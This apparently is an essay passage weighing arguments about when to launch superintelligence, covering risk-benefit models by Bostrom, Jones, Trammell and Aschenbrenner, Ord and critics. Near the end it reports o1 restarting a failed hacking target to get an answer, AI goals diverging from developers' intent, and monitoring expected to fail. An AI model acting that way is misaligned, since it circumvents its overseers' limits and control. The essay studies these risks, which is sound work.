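A person who discounts the future cares less about a year of life the further off it is. Here, discounting makes her want superintelligence later, because most of the reward lies centuries ahead. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the ordinary 40 years to about 18, so the reward is less than twice what she already has. If safety never improved, she would accept an immediate launch only at a risk below about 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

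Better health and greater wealth have the opposite effect. If a year of life after the launch is worth two of today's, the 44% rises to about 72%. Impatience can then favour launching sooner, because the better life begins as soon as the launch succeeds. With life twice as good, a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

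The last row of the table accounts for caution. As Bostrom says, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He takes a typical degree of caution from research in health economics. Someone that cautious would accept the flip only if winning multiplied her remaining life by more than two and a half. This makes her only somewhat more willing to wait for safer AI.

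A plan can be optimal in this model and still be very dangerous. In the cautious version, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a one in five chance of killing everybody. This plan is optimal because, under the model's assumptions, people would lose even more expected life by waiting longer.

Waiting longer than the optimum can also reduce life expectancy by relatively little. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader rebuilt the first model and calculated how long people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell only from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Someone who cares even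 slightly about people not yet born could therefore accept all of Bostrom's figures and still choose to wait a decade.

### Hurry first and pause later

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate. Until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it in their research. He expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns.

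In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, then 25% a year for the next twelve months. The rate then drops back to 5% a year and later to 2%. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, until the period of faster progress ends.

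Bostrom then supposes that people could also speed up the first stage. In the same scenario, the best plan is now to build AGI at once, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch five years earlier than before. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Hurrying adds a risk that the slogan omits. Skipping five years of safety work raises everyone's risk of death at launch from about 20% to about 26% in exchange for earlier benefits. The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also depends on developers stopping when they reach AGI, when competition may make stopping hardest. Bostrom acknowledges this difficulty and warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

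Safety tests would let people decide when to launch based on evidence instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, nobody knows how dangerous the AI is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. An AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes nine tests in ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight in ten, so a few passes barely distinguish them. Even such weak tests are of some use. In the five-year scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they bring the launch forward by two years, at a slightly higher risk, because repeated passes give people a reason to stop waiting.

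### The old, the poor and the young

The best launch date differs from person to person. By the simple rule, if safety improved by 10% a year, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying this year would do best to launch immediately at a risk of 50%. A healthy 20-year-old can expect to live for decades, so she has more time to wait. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers and economists think that policy should give extra weight to the worst off, and he argues that anyone who does so should favour an earlier launch.

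Bostrom also rejects the view that a life is complete after about 70 years, so that more years add little. On that view, the old have little to gain from superintelligence and the young could lose most of a normal life, which would justify waiting much longer. He suspects that people see little value in great age because they associate it with illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. The study suggests that old people value their lives more than others assume, but it is little evidence of whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to prolong their own.

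Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families doesn't determine when to launch advanced AI, because it can favor either a later or an earlier date. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he wants an earlier one for hers. That is fair, but the grandson has more to lose if the launch fails, sixty years of life compared with perhaps five for her.

The argument from the worst off also requires that they receive the treatment. The poorest countries waited longest for the smallpox vaccine. Suppose only one person in ten lives 1,400 years and the rest live 40. The average is still 176 years, which makes a launch look worthwhile at any risk of death below 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives and gaining nothing.

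A gap between the launch of superintelligence and the arrival of cures creates a similar problem for old people. If clinical trials and manufacturing take ten years, postponing the launch by a year may still postpone the cures by a year, so delay still does harm. But anyone who would die within those ten years faces the risk of the launch without getting the cures. Optimists might therefore be urging speed on behalf of people who are too old to benefit from it.

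### How much risk is wealth worth?

Superintelligence might also make people rich. Stanford economist Charles Jones studied that benefit in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year that people use it. They can use it for as long as they like, then switch it off for good and keep the wealth.

In Jones's model, another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but puts 1% of the total value of their lives at risk. The extra year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a person's annual consumption. Jones starts with a multiple of about six. It rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday means less to them while another year of life means more, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten.

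How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth:

| How satisfaction grows with wealth | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds as much as the last | 40 | About 55 times | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

Economists regard both curves as reasonable descriptions of how people feel about money, yet one leads to a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other to about one in 25. The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If each year of AI carried a 2% chance of extinction instead of 1%, people should stop at a multiple of five, and because they are already at six, they should never start.

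Bostrom points out in his summary of Jones's work that the tolerable risk becomes much larger if AI also lowers death rates. This is because extra wealth adds less and less satisfaction, while a healthy person can enjoy her eightieth year as much as her fortieth. If each doubling of wealth adds half as much satisfaction as the last, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is now, which would justify at most a 14% risk of death. Doubling the number of years a person has left, with no increase in wealth, would justify a risk of up to 50% if she valued every year equally.

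So the case for taking large risks with AI depends far more on longer life than on prosperity. This is a problem for optimists, because medicine is one of the fields where AI's benefits are likely to arrive late. An AI that doubled economic growth but did not slow ageing would justify only a small risk of extinction, unless the value people place on extra wealth closely follows Jones's first curve.

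### Would haste save the patients?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a hurried launch to kill the cancer patient along with her doctors and her children. They think narrower AI tools, built only for medicine, could help her without that danger.

Much of this disagreement is about how high the risk of disaster is. In Bostrom's first timing model, with a starting risk of 99%, the best wait before launch is about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 36 years if it falls by 1%. If safety never improves, the best choice is never to launch. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for expecting disaster can therefore use Bostrom's method and firmly oppose haste. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

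Their point about narrower tools is a more serious challenge to the method, because it changes the assumption about what happens while people wait. In his main results, Bostrom compares superintelligence with medicine much as it is now. He also considers the possibility that other medicine cuts death rates first. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, because most of them would live to see it.

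He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and a reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that anyone deciding when to launch would need that estimate. Bostrom replied that research on ageing has moved slowly, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Both have a point. Rentosertib and the proteins that Claude designed show that existing AI can help to develop medicines, but neither slows ageing. Each condition that weaker AI can cure reduces what people gain by rushing to build a stronger one.

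Other readers objected that the model allows only two outcomes of a launch, a very long life or a quick death. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which some would think worse than dying. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Neither possibility has a reliable probability, so it is hard to say which way including both would move the model's result.

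### Who agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent. At 58 he is older than most people and so ought to find Bostrom's argument more attractive than they do, but he thinks it misrepresents what people want. If an ordinary person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he says, she would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

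Häggström is guessing about the answers, but he has identified a real gap. Bostrom's measure of caution comes from studies of how people value the length of their own lives. A patient choosing between treatments does not expect a bad result to kill her family and everyone else she knows. Many people alive today also want humanity to continue after they die, so even a view that counts only existing people could take that preference into account.

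Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent, though a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, which even Häggström thinks may be too much. But he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for the most momentous act in history.

Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that someone can still work out the odds to help her choose. That defends the calculation but leaves open who may act on it. In ordinary surgery each patient decides for herself, but a company that launched a superintelligence would make that choice for eight billion people, including those who had refused.

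An optimist can reply that a ban also overrides people. A dying man who wants to take the gamble cannot take it alone, and if others forbid it, he dies because of their caution. His complaint is a serious one, and it is a good reason to speed up treatments that endanger nobody else. But medicine treats imposing a treatment differently from withholding one. Doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save her life, while regulators often refuse a willing patient a drug they consider too dangerous, and they would have a stronger reason to refuse if the drug might kill everyone in the hospital.

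### What Bostrom says he has shown

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* challenged the use of the 97% figure by comparing a 97% chance that everyone dies with killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases. Almost anyone would call the certain killing monstrous, but the reader thought the gamble was worse because the killing would at least leave survivors who could have children.

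Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that, on the stated assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. He had never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores fairness between people and the diminishing value of extra years, so he went on to build other models. He also thought there might be reasons to regard deliberately killing a random part of the population differently from allowing a technology to proceed. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complex morality, worth examining separately.

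Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a case for recklessness without taking responsibility for it, and he worries that powerful people will read the conclusions and skip the conditions. He has some grounds for this. Bostrom writes that his models do not support any particular policy by themselves, but he also states flatly that surgery is the right comparison for superintelligence, which is true only if one leaves out future generations.

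Bostrom defended his choice in the discussion by saying that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on current services than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave large debts to their successors. His critics accepted that people care less about future generations than about their own, but pointed out that this is very different from not minding if humanity ends, as long as everyone now alive has a good life first.

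## Whether faster progress makes human survival more likely

Some optimists think humanity is more likely to survive if technology advances faster. Nuclear weapons already exist, biologists can make viruses more dangerous, and the climate is warming. If people stopped inventing tomorrow, these dangers would remain, and people would give up the chance to invent defences against them.

### Stagnation and the time of perils

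William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, makes this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes. If the climber stays where he is, he will tire and fall, so he must reach the top to be safe. MacAskill also imagines what would have happened if technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s. People would have kept burning coal and oil, with no solar panels or nuclear reactors to replace them, until they wrecked the climate or ran out of fuel.

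Stagnation could come without anyone choosing it. MacAskill points out that new ideas are getting harder to find. Growth has continued because more and more people have looked for them, but the world's population will probably peak this century. AI systems that did research could make up for the shortage of researchers, though he does not assume they will.

In *Is Humanity Just Beginning?*, an essay from the same year carried by RealClearHistory, MacAskill calls humanity's ability to end itself the most profound development of the past century. But *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critical review in The New Republic, notes that he does not think climate change or nuclear war would necessarily doom civilisation. The less likely those two are to cause human extinction, the more the case against stagnation depends on the risk from engineered pathogens.

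MacAskill's climber is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". People have become powerful enough to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to prevent it. If they survive this period, they may be safe for a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the same period the precipice. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he means a uniquely dangerous stretch of humanity's journey, not a cliff from which people should pull back. Nearly all of the danger comes from humans themselves. Researchers have estimated from the long survival of humans and other mammals that natural catastrophes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year.

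Even a small annual risk of extinction becomes large over time if it persists. At 0.2% a year, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving 350 years and a 14% chance of surviving 1,000. But the risk could fall even if technology stopped advancing, because political changes can also make people safer. Between 1986 and today, governments cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 to about 12,000, mostly because of treaties and the end of the Cold War.

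### State risk and transition risk

Whether faster progress helps depends on the kind of risk. Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear war is an example, because every year with nuclear weapons brings another chance that someone will use them. A transition risk arises only once, when the world moves from one level of technology to the next. Switching on the first superintelligence would be an example, if it soon either turned against its makers or proved safe.

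Suppose humanity needs 100 years at the present pace to reach a level of technology that makes it safe, and the state risk until then is 0.2% a year. Its chance of surviving that long is 0.998^100, or about 82%. If humanity doubles the pace and passes through the same levels in 50 years, the chance rises to about 90%.

Now suppose the danger lies in the inventions themselves, and ten future inventions each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe when people first try them. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98^10, again about 82%, whether people develop them over 50 years or 100. If hurrying makes people careless and raises the risk of each invention to 3%, the chance falls to 74%.

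| Source of danger | Chance of survival over 100 years | Chance of survival over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 82% | 90% |
| Ten inventions at 2% each | 82% | 82% |
| Ten inventions at 2% each, or 3% if people hurry | 82% | 74% |
| Both 0.2% a year and ten inventions at 2%, or 3% if people hurry | 67% | 67% |

In the last row, the gain from spending less time in danger and the loss from carelessness almost cancel. With these numbers, doubling the pace makes humanity safer only if it raises the danger of each invention by less than about 50%.

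### The Trammell–Aschenbrenner model

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner developed the most influential model of this trade-off and have revised it substantially. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) modeled a society that divides its workers and scientists between consumer goods and safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced this with a simpler model in which technology advances along a single path, and they added transition risk. They concluded that speeding up technology typically lowers the total risk of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth* from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) found that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth can make people both richer and safer.

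The simplest part of the model covers state risk. Write *A* for the level of technology and δ(*A*) for the yearly hazard rate at that level. The time people spend near each level is one divided by the speed *v*(*A*) at which they pass through it. Adding up the danger over all levels gives the total

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−*X*). In the example above, *X* is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is about 82%. Greater speed makes *X* smaller because *v* is in the denominator. Even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, people have to pass through them anyway, and they are exposed for less time if they pass through quickly.

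This reasoning requires that technology eventually make the world safe. If it never does, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe will eventually happen, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration cannot then reduce the chance of lasting survival, which is already zero, but they acknowledge that it could bring the catastrophe forward. For example, humanity could expect to last 10,000 years if it stopped advancing technology when the hazard was 0.01% a year, but only a century if it hurried on to a permanent hazard of 1% a year. Even someone who thinks humanity is doomed therefore has an excellent reason to prefer stopping at the lower hazard.

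A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued that stopping technological progress might be better than continuing if the danger is low now but would become very high before it fell. Suppose continuing carries a 50% risk of extinction but leads to permanent safety, while stopping carries a 0.01% risk every year forever. People who stop would have a 90% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, compared with 50% for those who continue. Continuing gives better odds only over periods longer than about 7,000 years. So the case against stagnation depends partly on caring about the very distant future, which most people who want cures soon are not thinking about.

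### Why wealth might buy safety

Technology has so far made humanity more dangerous to itself, so the hope that it will eventually make humanity safer needs some support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, as in Jones's model, that people value extra consumption less and staying alive more as they get richer, so they become willing to give up more of their income for safety. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner adds that poor people can't think about much beyond making a living, while richer people start to care about the environment and threats to life.

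Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution, which rises with output early in industrialisation and falls later as people become rich enough to insist on clean air. The graph is an upside-down U, known as an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner predict a Kuznets curve for existential risk, with the time of perils at the top. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which compares Aschenbrenner's work with Jones's, agrees that standard economic models predict safety will become a higher priority and that these models seem to fit the data.

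In the 2024 model, a planner decides each year how much of the world's potential consumption to sacrifice for safety. The planner need not care much about the distant future. For humanity to have any chance of lasting survival, two conditions must hold:

1. People could make the world safer by keeping their standard of living fixed and spending everything extra on safety.
2. Each doubling of consumption adds less to people's satisfaction than the one before.

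The second condition determines how strongly wealth increases the demand for safety. If each doubling of income adds half as much satisfaction as the last, someone whose income has doubled three times loses only an eighth as much satisfaction from giving up a tenth of it as they would have before. If each doubling adds as much as the last, giving up a tenth always takes away the same amount of satisfaction. People then spend more on safety as they get richer, but the spending rises too slowly to stop the total risk from growing without limit, so humanity's chance of lasting survival is zero. These two cases match Jones's two curves, which therefore lead to different conclusions about survival, as they did about how long to use a risky AI.

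Growth also helps before it happens, because people who expect a much richer future have more reason to protect it and so accept stricter safety rules today.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a simulation that starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year, rises until about 2049 and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for good from today. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

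That gain is valuable when eight billion lives are at stake, but it would vanish if the leap itself carried just over a 1% chance of catastrophe. The danger also continues after the peak. Under the paper's formula, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, and most of the remaining risk comes after 2049.

### How haste changes the answer

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly danger depend on the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year and halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous, so the total risk doubles. Stopping completely would avoid transition risk, because people would never try the later inventions, but it would leave them with whatever state risk they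 already had.

A good policy response can make faster progress less dangerous. When several risky experiments happen at once, one safety measure may cover all of them. Testing a city's sewage for new viruses, for example, guards against accidents at every laboratory. In the 2024 model, if societies already make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is well above 1, up to a limit of 5 with the values used in the simulation. According to the paper, this exaggerates the benefit, because many precautions, such as protective equipment, have to be provided separately for each laboratory. The higher limit also applies only once sacrifices for safety have begun, which happens in about 2049 in the simulation. Before then, the limit is 1.

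The December 2025 version combines both kinds of risk. If haste makes each experiment more dangerous, there may be a best speed, beyond which total risk rises. As long as any state risk exists, that best speed is above zero. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes this passage and tells executives that risk is "outrun" and that the only way to soften the fall is forward. This misreads the passage, because a best speed above zero rules out stopping for good but could still be slower than the present speed.

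### Would societies buy enough safety?

Ben Snodin, who examined the 2020 model in a series of online posts with help from Trammell, concluded that it should change people's views only a little. His main complaint is that the equation for risk fixes in advance how much danger each unit of consumption adds and how much each unit of safety spending removes. But both depend on which technologies people develop, in what order, and on how well important institutions hold up. Advanced AI might make safety spending far more or far less effective than it is today. The third post in the series, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, lists other omissions, such as malicious people and inventions that cause a catastrophe as soon as someone discovers them.

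Snodin did think some of the conclusions were robust. Richer people have reason to spend more on protecting their future, and the idea of a time of perils doesn't require many guesses about particular technologies. The 2024 version still relies on a simple equation, but it answers part of his criticism. It no longer needs the population to grow forever, as Aschenbrenner's first model did, and it includes danger from discovery itself.

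Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made a more damaging objection. In the model, a single planner makes decisions for the whole world. Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons and would have stopped Covid at the start, so the model leaves out nearly everything that makes the world dangerous. Trammell replied that people fail to buy safety mainly because they neglect future generations, and the model allows for that because its planner may be impatient. He guessed that the United States would pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared as much about foreigners as about Americans, and many thousands of times as much or more if it cared as much about the future as about the present.

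Shulman objected that governments do more than neglect safety. They deliberately fund dangerous projects when they fear that a rival will get ahead, and wealth does not remove this fear. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their warheads while they were growing richer. Caring more about the future could even make such rivalries worse, since a government may think that the whole future depends on its side winning. Shulman's argument seems stronger where the danger comes from rivalry, though Trammell may be right about accidents that a careful company or regulator could prevent.

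Little evidence so far suggests that wealth has led to much protection against existential risk. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing this risk, roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort because it omits the cost of regulation and spending on preventing smaller disasters. They also concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

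Faster progress reduces risk only if safety can keep up with it. Suppose each new generation of technology doubles the danger, while better laws and institutions halve it every 20 years, however fast technology advances. The danger then falls over time if a new generation arrives every 40 years, but rises if one arrives every ten.

### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall as far as believers in a time of perils suppose. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he starts from a puzzle about people who think that reducing the risk of extinction is overwhelmingly important because the risk is high. If the risk is high in every century, humanity will not last long anyway, so removing the danger from one century gains very little.

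Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to complete four more centuries, or five if people remove all of this century's risk. If the risk is only 2% a century, removing this century's risk also adds one century, raising the expectation from 49 to 50. But if the risk is 20% in this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk raises the expectation from 800 centuries to 1,000.

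A pessimist who thinks that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else therefore needs the time of perils to be real and fairly short. According to Harris's *Summary* of a later version of the paper, Thorstad argues against the claim that making extinction slightly less likely is far more important than fighting poverty or disease. He does not deny that a time of perils is possible, but he thinks its supporters have mostly asserted it rather than argued for it. Hoping that risk will fall is not a reason to expect it to fall a hundredfold or more and stay low for many thousands of years.

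Thorstad also criticised Aschenbrenner's early model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when people who fear extinction mostly fear particular technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the time of perils lacked a good defence before their work, and they believe their newer model avoids his criticism because danger in it rises with technology. That seems right, but their simulation also gives Thorstad some support, because the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve, which would make the time of perils very long.

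The same doubt weakens the argument for speed. Hurrying through the dangerous levels makes sense only if there are safe ones beyond them.

### Astronomical waste

If humanity reaches safety, it may have an immense future, and some philosophers think this should dominate every decision about speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates that people could settle enough planets in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to support 10^23 human beings at a time. Almost all the energy from its stars now goes unused, so on his figures every second of delay in settling it loses about 100 trillion possible lives.

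Bostrom concludes that someone who counts future lives should care more about preventing extinction than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what humanity could have, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

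This argument takes the impersonal view, which Bostrom's 2026 models leave aside. His figure of ten million years holds only if people are safe while they wait. If the state risk is 0.2% a year and superintelligence would end it, waiting five years adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the one-point reduction that the delay was meant to achieve.

On the impersonal view, then, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the launch safer by more than about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.75 points if only people now alive count. Someone who cares about every future generation should still be more willing to wait, but for years or decades to gain a few points of safety, not millions of years.

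### When does progress have lasting value?

Ord raises the more basic question of whether bringing all progress forward does any lasting good. His *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* measures the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things go over time. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought, uses this method to examine what would happen if technology, wealth, institutions and morals all moved ahead by one year.

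Humanity will not last for ever, and Ord shows that the overall effect of faster progress depends on what ends humanity. Because life has mostly been improving, faster progress would make each later year better than it would otherwise have been, and economists usually treat this as a permanent benefit.

Suppose the quality of life over the next five decades would be 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and then humanity would come to an end. The total is 35. If people skip ahead by a decade, there are two possibilities:

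| What ends humanity | Quality of life in each decade | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change of pace | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 35 |
| A faster pace, with the end at a fixed date | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 40 |
| A faster pace, with the end a decade sooner | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 30 |

If progress moved ahead by a decade, an asteroid or the death of the sun would still come on the same date, so people would gain an extra decade at the highest level reached. But a fatal invention would also come a decade sooner, so people would live through the same history with its first decade missing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears fewer songs overall.

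Ord calls himself a natural optimist and does not argue that progress is bad. He also doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He notes that if the last years of human history are ten times as good as the present ones, speeding up is worthwhile even with only slightly more than a 10% chance that the end has a fixed date. He complains that histories of progress, however thorough, provide no evidence on this question. Many economists miss the problem because their models run for ever or discount the future so heavily that the end hardly affects the result.

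One reader replied that if the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and progress will eventually end that suffering, people should want to get past this part of history quickly. Ord thought this could be correct, but pointed out that few defenders of progress would want to make the argument.

Ord's result differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's because they assume different kinds of danger. Skipping a year of state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, improves people's odds of survival. With a transition risk, such as a dangerous invention, faster progress only makes people face the danger earlier. Ord also limits his argument to shifting progress forward. Even if hurrying is wrong, stopping could be much worse, especially if a society that stops advancing tends to decline.

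### From technology in general to AI

Optimists have applied these results to AI. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs. It suggests that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, people should want to take them in five years instead of 20, and that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. It also mentions Jones's more cautious findings.

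The ladder illustrates state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous position. Much of the fear about superintelligence instead concerns risk that comes with each step, as when a climber may slip whenever he moves his foot. Moving faster does not reduce that risk. In Jones's model of AI, the danger of each step does not depend on when it is taken, so speed does not change the total risk unless people respond by becoming more or less careful. Growth models cannot settle whether haste makes building AI more dangerous, because that depends on the companies and machines involved.

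A second difficulty is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies when everything that affects the danger advances together, but AI is one technology, and it speeds up work on computers much more than clinical trials or treaties. If it helps people design new pathogens years before it helps them approve vaccines, the world could become more dangerous even though both would have arrived eventually.

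Wealth may also come too late to help. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why many of Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years, when most debate about AI risk concerned the next 20 to 100. At 2% growth, incomes take 35 years to double. AI might make people rich much faster, but the danger from building it would come before most of the wealth and the extra demand for safety that wealth brings.

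Still, the optimists' best argument is that AI could reduce other dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave rough estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century: one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and one in ten from AI that does not share human values. Suppose a safe superintelligence would eliminate the first three risks. Spread evenly over the century, they add up to about a third of a percentage point per decade, so getting the superintelligence ten years sooner would avoid about that much risk. If hurrying raised the risk from AI from 10% to 11%, the added risk would be about three times the risk avoided.

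Someone who thinks the other dangers add up to 0.2% a year would gain two percentage points from the same ten years, and could reasonably accept that extra risk. She would need to explain why her figure is about six times Ord's, since he takes these dangers seriously too. She would also need to believe that superintelligence would end those dangers without introducing new weapons.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their work is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because one of the main ways growth makes people safer in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner. They name Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of the opposite view, which they say nothing in their paper supports.

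Economists who model AI directly have reached more cautious conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compared possible futures, from great abundance to extinction, in which AI can do all economically valuable work. They found that a rational person would devote substantial resources to reducing the risk of extinction, far more than the world does now, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop such AI.

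## Why rapid AI development can create danger

Growth models treat the danger of building AI as a number that somebody else must supply. Safety-focused writers try to explain why the number might be high, and why haste might raise it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The abilities of AI systems grow faster than people's understanding of those systems.
2. People could not undo some failures of a very capable AI, so they cannot rely on trial and error.
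3. Competition between companies, and between countries, shortens testing.
4. Powerful tools also reach people who would misuse them.
5. Therefore rapid development creates dangers that slower development would reduce.

Irreversible mistakes and malicious users would be a problem even if AI took a century to build, so the case against rapid development depends on the claims about understanding and competition.

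Safety-focused writers say that present alignment techniques are too primitive, much as optimists say of present medicine. According to *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, even people who are hopeful about monitoring AI typically expect it to break down once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the essay considers it plausible that the various methods will all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Shared weaknesses make such a joint failure more likely. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only once in a thousand, but if they fail for the same reason, three are no better than one.

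A person can think rapid AI development is potentially dangerous and still be pleased with today's AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an average human would want after long reflection, he would probably choose Claude. But he remains very worried about future systems.

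Although the limits of present medicine are a reason to develop AI quickly, alignment methods are also primitive, which is a reason to wait. The case for waiting is weaker if Bostrom is right that safety research will advance fastest once researchers have more capable systems to study.

### The argument that everyone would die

Yudkowsky recalls in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he spent several years as an accelerationist, wanting to build AI as quickly as possible, before he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, makes the most forceful case against haste.

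The danger begins with how companies make AI. To build a large language model, engineers start with billions of random numbers and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the system's output scores well. They understand the procedure, but they cannot tell from the finished numbers what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI as grown rather than crafted.

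Training that rewards success also rewards persistence, because a system that looks for a way around an obstacle scores better than one that gives up. Training therefore tends to produce systems that act as if they want to reach a goal, whatever goes on inside them. The book gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which in 2024 attempted a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a way to start the target and obtained the answer.

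According to this argument, an AI's goals will not be the ones its developers intended. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar because sweet food supplied energy. When people became clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy their desires without getting energy or passing on their genes. An AI might similarly behave well throughout training because good behaviour happened to coincide with its real goal. With more power and more options, it could pursue that goal directly.

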